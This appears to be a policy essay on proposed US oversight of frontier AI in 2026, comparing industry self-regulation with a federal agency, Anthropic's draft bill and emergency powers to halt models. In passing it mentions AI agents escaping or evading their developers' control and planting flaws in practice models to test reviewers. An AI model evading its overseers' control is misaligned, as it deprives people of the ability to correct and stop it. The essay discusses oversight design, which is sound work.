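Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on 7 October 2026. Under it, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model, MeriTalk reports. Government and outside experts would also keep testing the models. Developers would have to give these testers the access they need and report serious incidents, including loss of control over an agent.

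In February, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill to write the government's testing centre into law and develop voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. By October she wanted standards that IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* describes as enforceable. She also proposed holding developers legally accountable for foreseeable harms and protecting employees who report safety concerns.

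The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the choice of NIST because NIST's standards are usually voluntary. Cantwell would have to make them mandatory. NIST knows how to write standards with industry but has little experience punishing companies that ignore them, so Congress would need to give it new powers or let another agency enforce the standards.

### Objections to starting with private review

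Private review could reduce the pressure on legislators to act. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* recommends self-regulation partly for this reason, quoting the law professor Aram Gavoor's observation that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside rules. Supporters of a public agency see this effect as the danger, and some experiments suggest that voluntary programmes weaken support for stricter laws.

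The best reply is that private review also develops what a law needs, such as tested methods and trained auditors, as voluntary standards did for the American electricity grid. The push for legislation also continued after the White House Accord. Cantwell published her framework eight days later, and in mid-October the press reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. But this is weak evidence, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the accord.

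Leading companies could also write terms that exclude their rivals. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made this charge when he called the large American developers a "cartel". If a new standard required tests that cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. The larger company might support the standard even if the tests did little for safety.

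Supporters of private review can answer that it would exempt smaller developers, and that companies influence public rules too. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a self-regulatory organisation would replace opaque lobbying with a formal process that includes the government and outsiders. This is a good defence of a supervised body, but the companies planned their own authority without government oversight. Public agencies face the same suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Under a public agency, however, a smaller rival could usually comment on a draft rule and challenge the final one in court.

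The objection about time is the hardest to assess. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, a year spent proving that voluntary review works could take up most of the time left before such AI exists.

But a public agency would probably be late too. If Congress began in January 2027 and passed a law as quickly as California passed SB 813, and the agency then took as long as FERC did to make its first standards enforceable, the standards would take effect in May 2030. Waiting a year to see whether voluntary review works would delay them until May 2031, but even the earlier date is about two years after the end of Amodei's range. Private reviewers can work in the meantime, so they would delay the standards only if legislators waited for their results before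 starting on a law.

### Whether Congress would pass it

In September 2026, senators from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI developers' products and demand proof that the developers were taking reasonable precautions. The government might also have gained the power to block a model, though the company could have challenged this in court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, names the Republican majority leader, John Thune, among the negotiators. OpenAI supports the compulsory audits in the Frontier Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

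The idea therefore has support in both parties and in the industry, but the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive bill. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign such a bill. The incoming Democratic majorities could not override a veto alone, so unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans join them, Congress may not be able to create a federal agency until a new president takes office in 2029.

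A compromise might also reduce oversight. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In return, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if it posed an imminent danger on a very large scale. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

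The blogger thezvi argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft bill gives up important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. In a response reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some members of Congress would hesitate to pass a law that did not limit regulation at some level. He also promised to revise the section on state laws. ARI's approach is safer because complying with federal rules would satisfy a state's requirement only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

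### Staff and political control

Hiring is limited more by what an agency can pay each person than by the total cost. At the top of the standard federal pay scale in 2025, 100 technical staff would cost less than $20 million a year in salaries. At $1 million each, Thomas's benchmark, they would cost $100 million, ten times the American testing centre's allocation but still small for a national regulator. An industry-funded body could pay market wages without special permission. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's hiring and pay powers, and the bill Cantwell co-sponsored in February would make it easier for federal agencies to hire AI experts.

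The government already employs some of the people it needs. Ramzanali told the Senate that it has biologists and nuclear weapons experts, including at the national laboratories. Specialists in whether AI agents evade their developers' control are probably harder to find in government, so an agency might need private reviewers most for that work.

Political control is a more serious worry. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute influenced the June decision, which is a good reason for published rules. But the June controls show that a president can block models without a new agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal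 scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

A statute could limit the power as well as grant it. Anthropic's draft would prevent any official or department from suspending a model without going through Commerce and the court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft's emergency powers weaker than the Frontier Act's, but says that might make sense to someone who did not trust the president to use such powers responsibly.

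ARI would let senior officials stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, in which case it could stay in force while the court decided. A mistake or a grudge could therefore take a safe model offline for days. The risk under Anthropic's draft is that a dangerous model could stay in use until a judge ruled. The better rule depends on how quickly the danger could spread and how often officials would abuse the power.

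### Whether a law could fix poor tests in place

Amodei himself gives the best evidence against his position. He writes that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, the unimportant ones will very likely take up 95% of its compliance work while the list misses some of the biggest risks. The 95% figure is only his impression, but the problem is real, and a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a law. OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal covers overriding state laws in far more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them.

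Lawmakers can reduce this risk by leaving the tests out of the statute. ARI would write the types of risk into law but have the regulator revise the standards on a fixed schedule, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI would also require that no revision lower the level of safety. This would stop companies from weakening the rules, but it could make a useless test hard to remove, because someone would have to show that dropping it made nobody less safe. The regulator could avoid this by giving each new test an expiry date and renewing only those that had found real problems or seemed likely to.

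### Facts and trust

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could plant flaws in practice models to compare how well government and private reviewers find them, survey legislators before and after a voluntary programme begins, and track whether agencies fill their technical posts. When AI will become much more dangerous is also a factual question, though people may have to act before they know the answer.

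Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Suppose two people agree that a test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly fails one in 20 safe ones. One might want a public agency to act on the result because she fears companies racing for profit, while the other might object because he fears that a president would use false alarms to punish disfavored companies. Better tests would narrow their dispute by reducing the number of doubtful cases, but the two could still disagree about whom to trust to decide the rest.

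City Journal makes both kinds of claim when it says that nobody in government "can or should" work out how to regulate AI. The American and British testing institutes are evidence against the claim that nobody can, since both have found vulnerabilities that OpenAI missed. This does not settle whether anyone in government should, because finding a flaw takes technical skill, while the power to halt a product must also be safe to give to officials who may be biased or careless.
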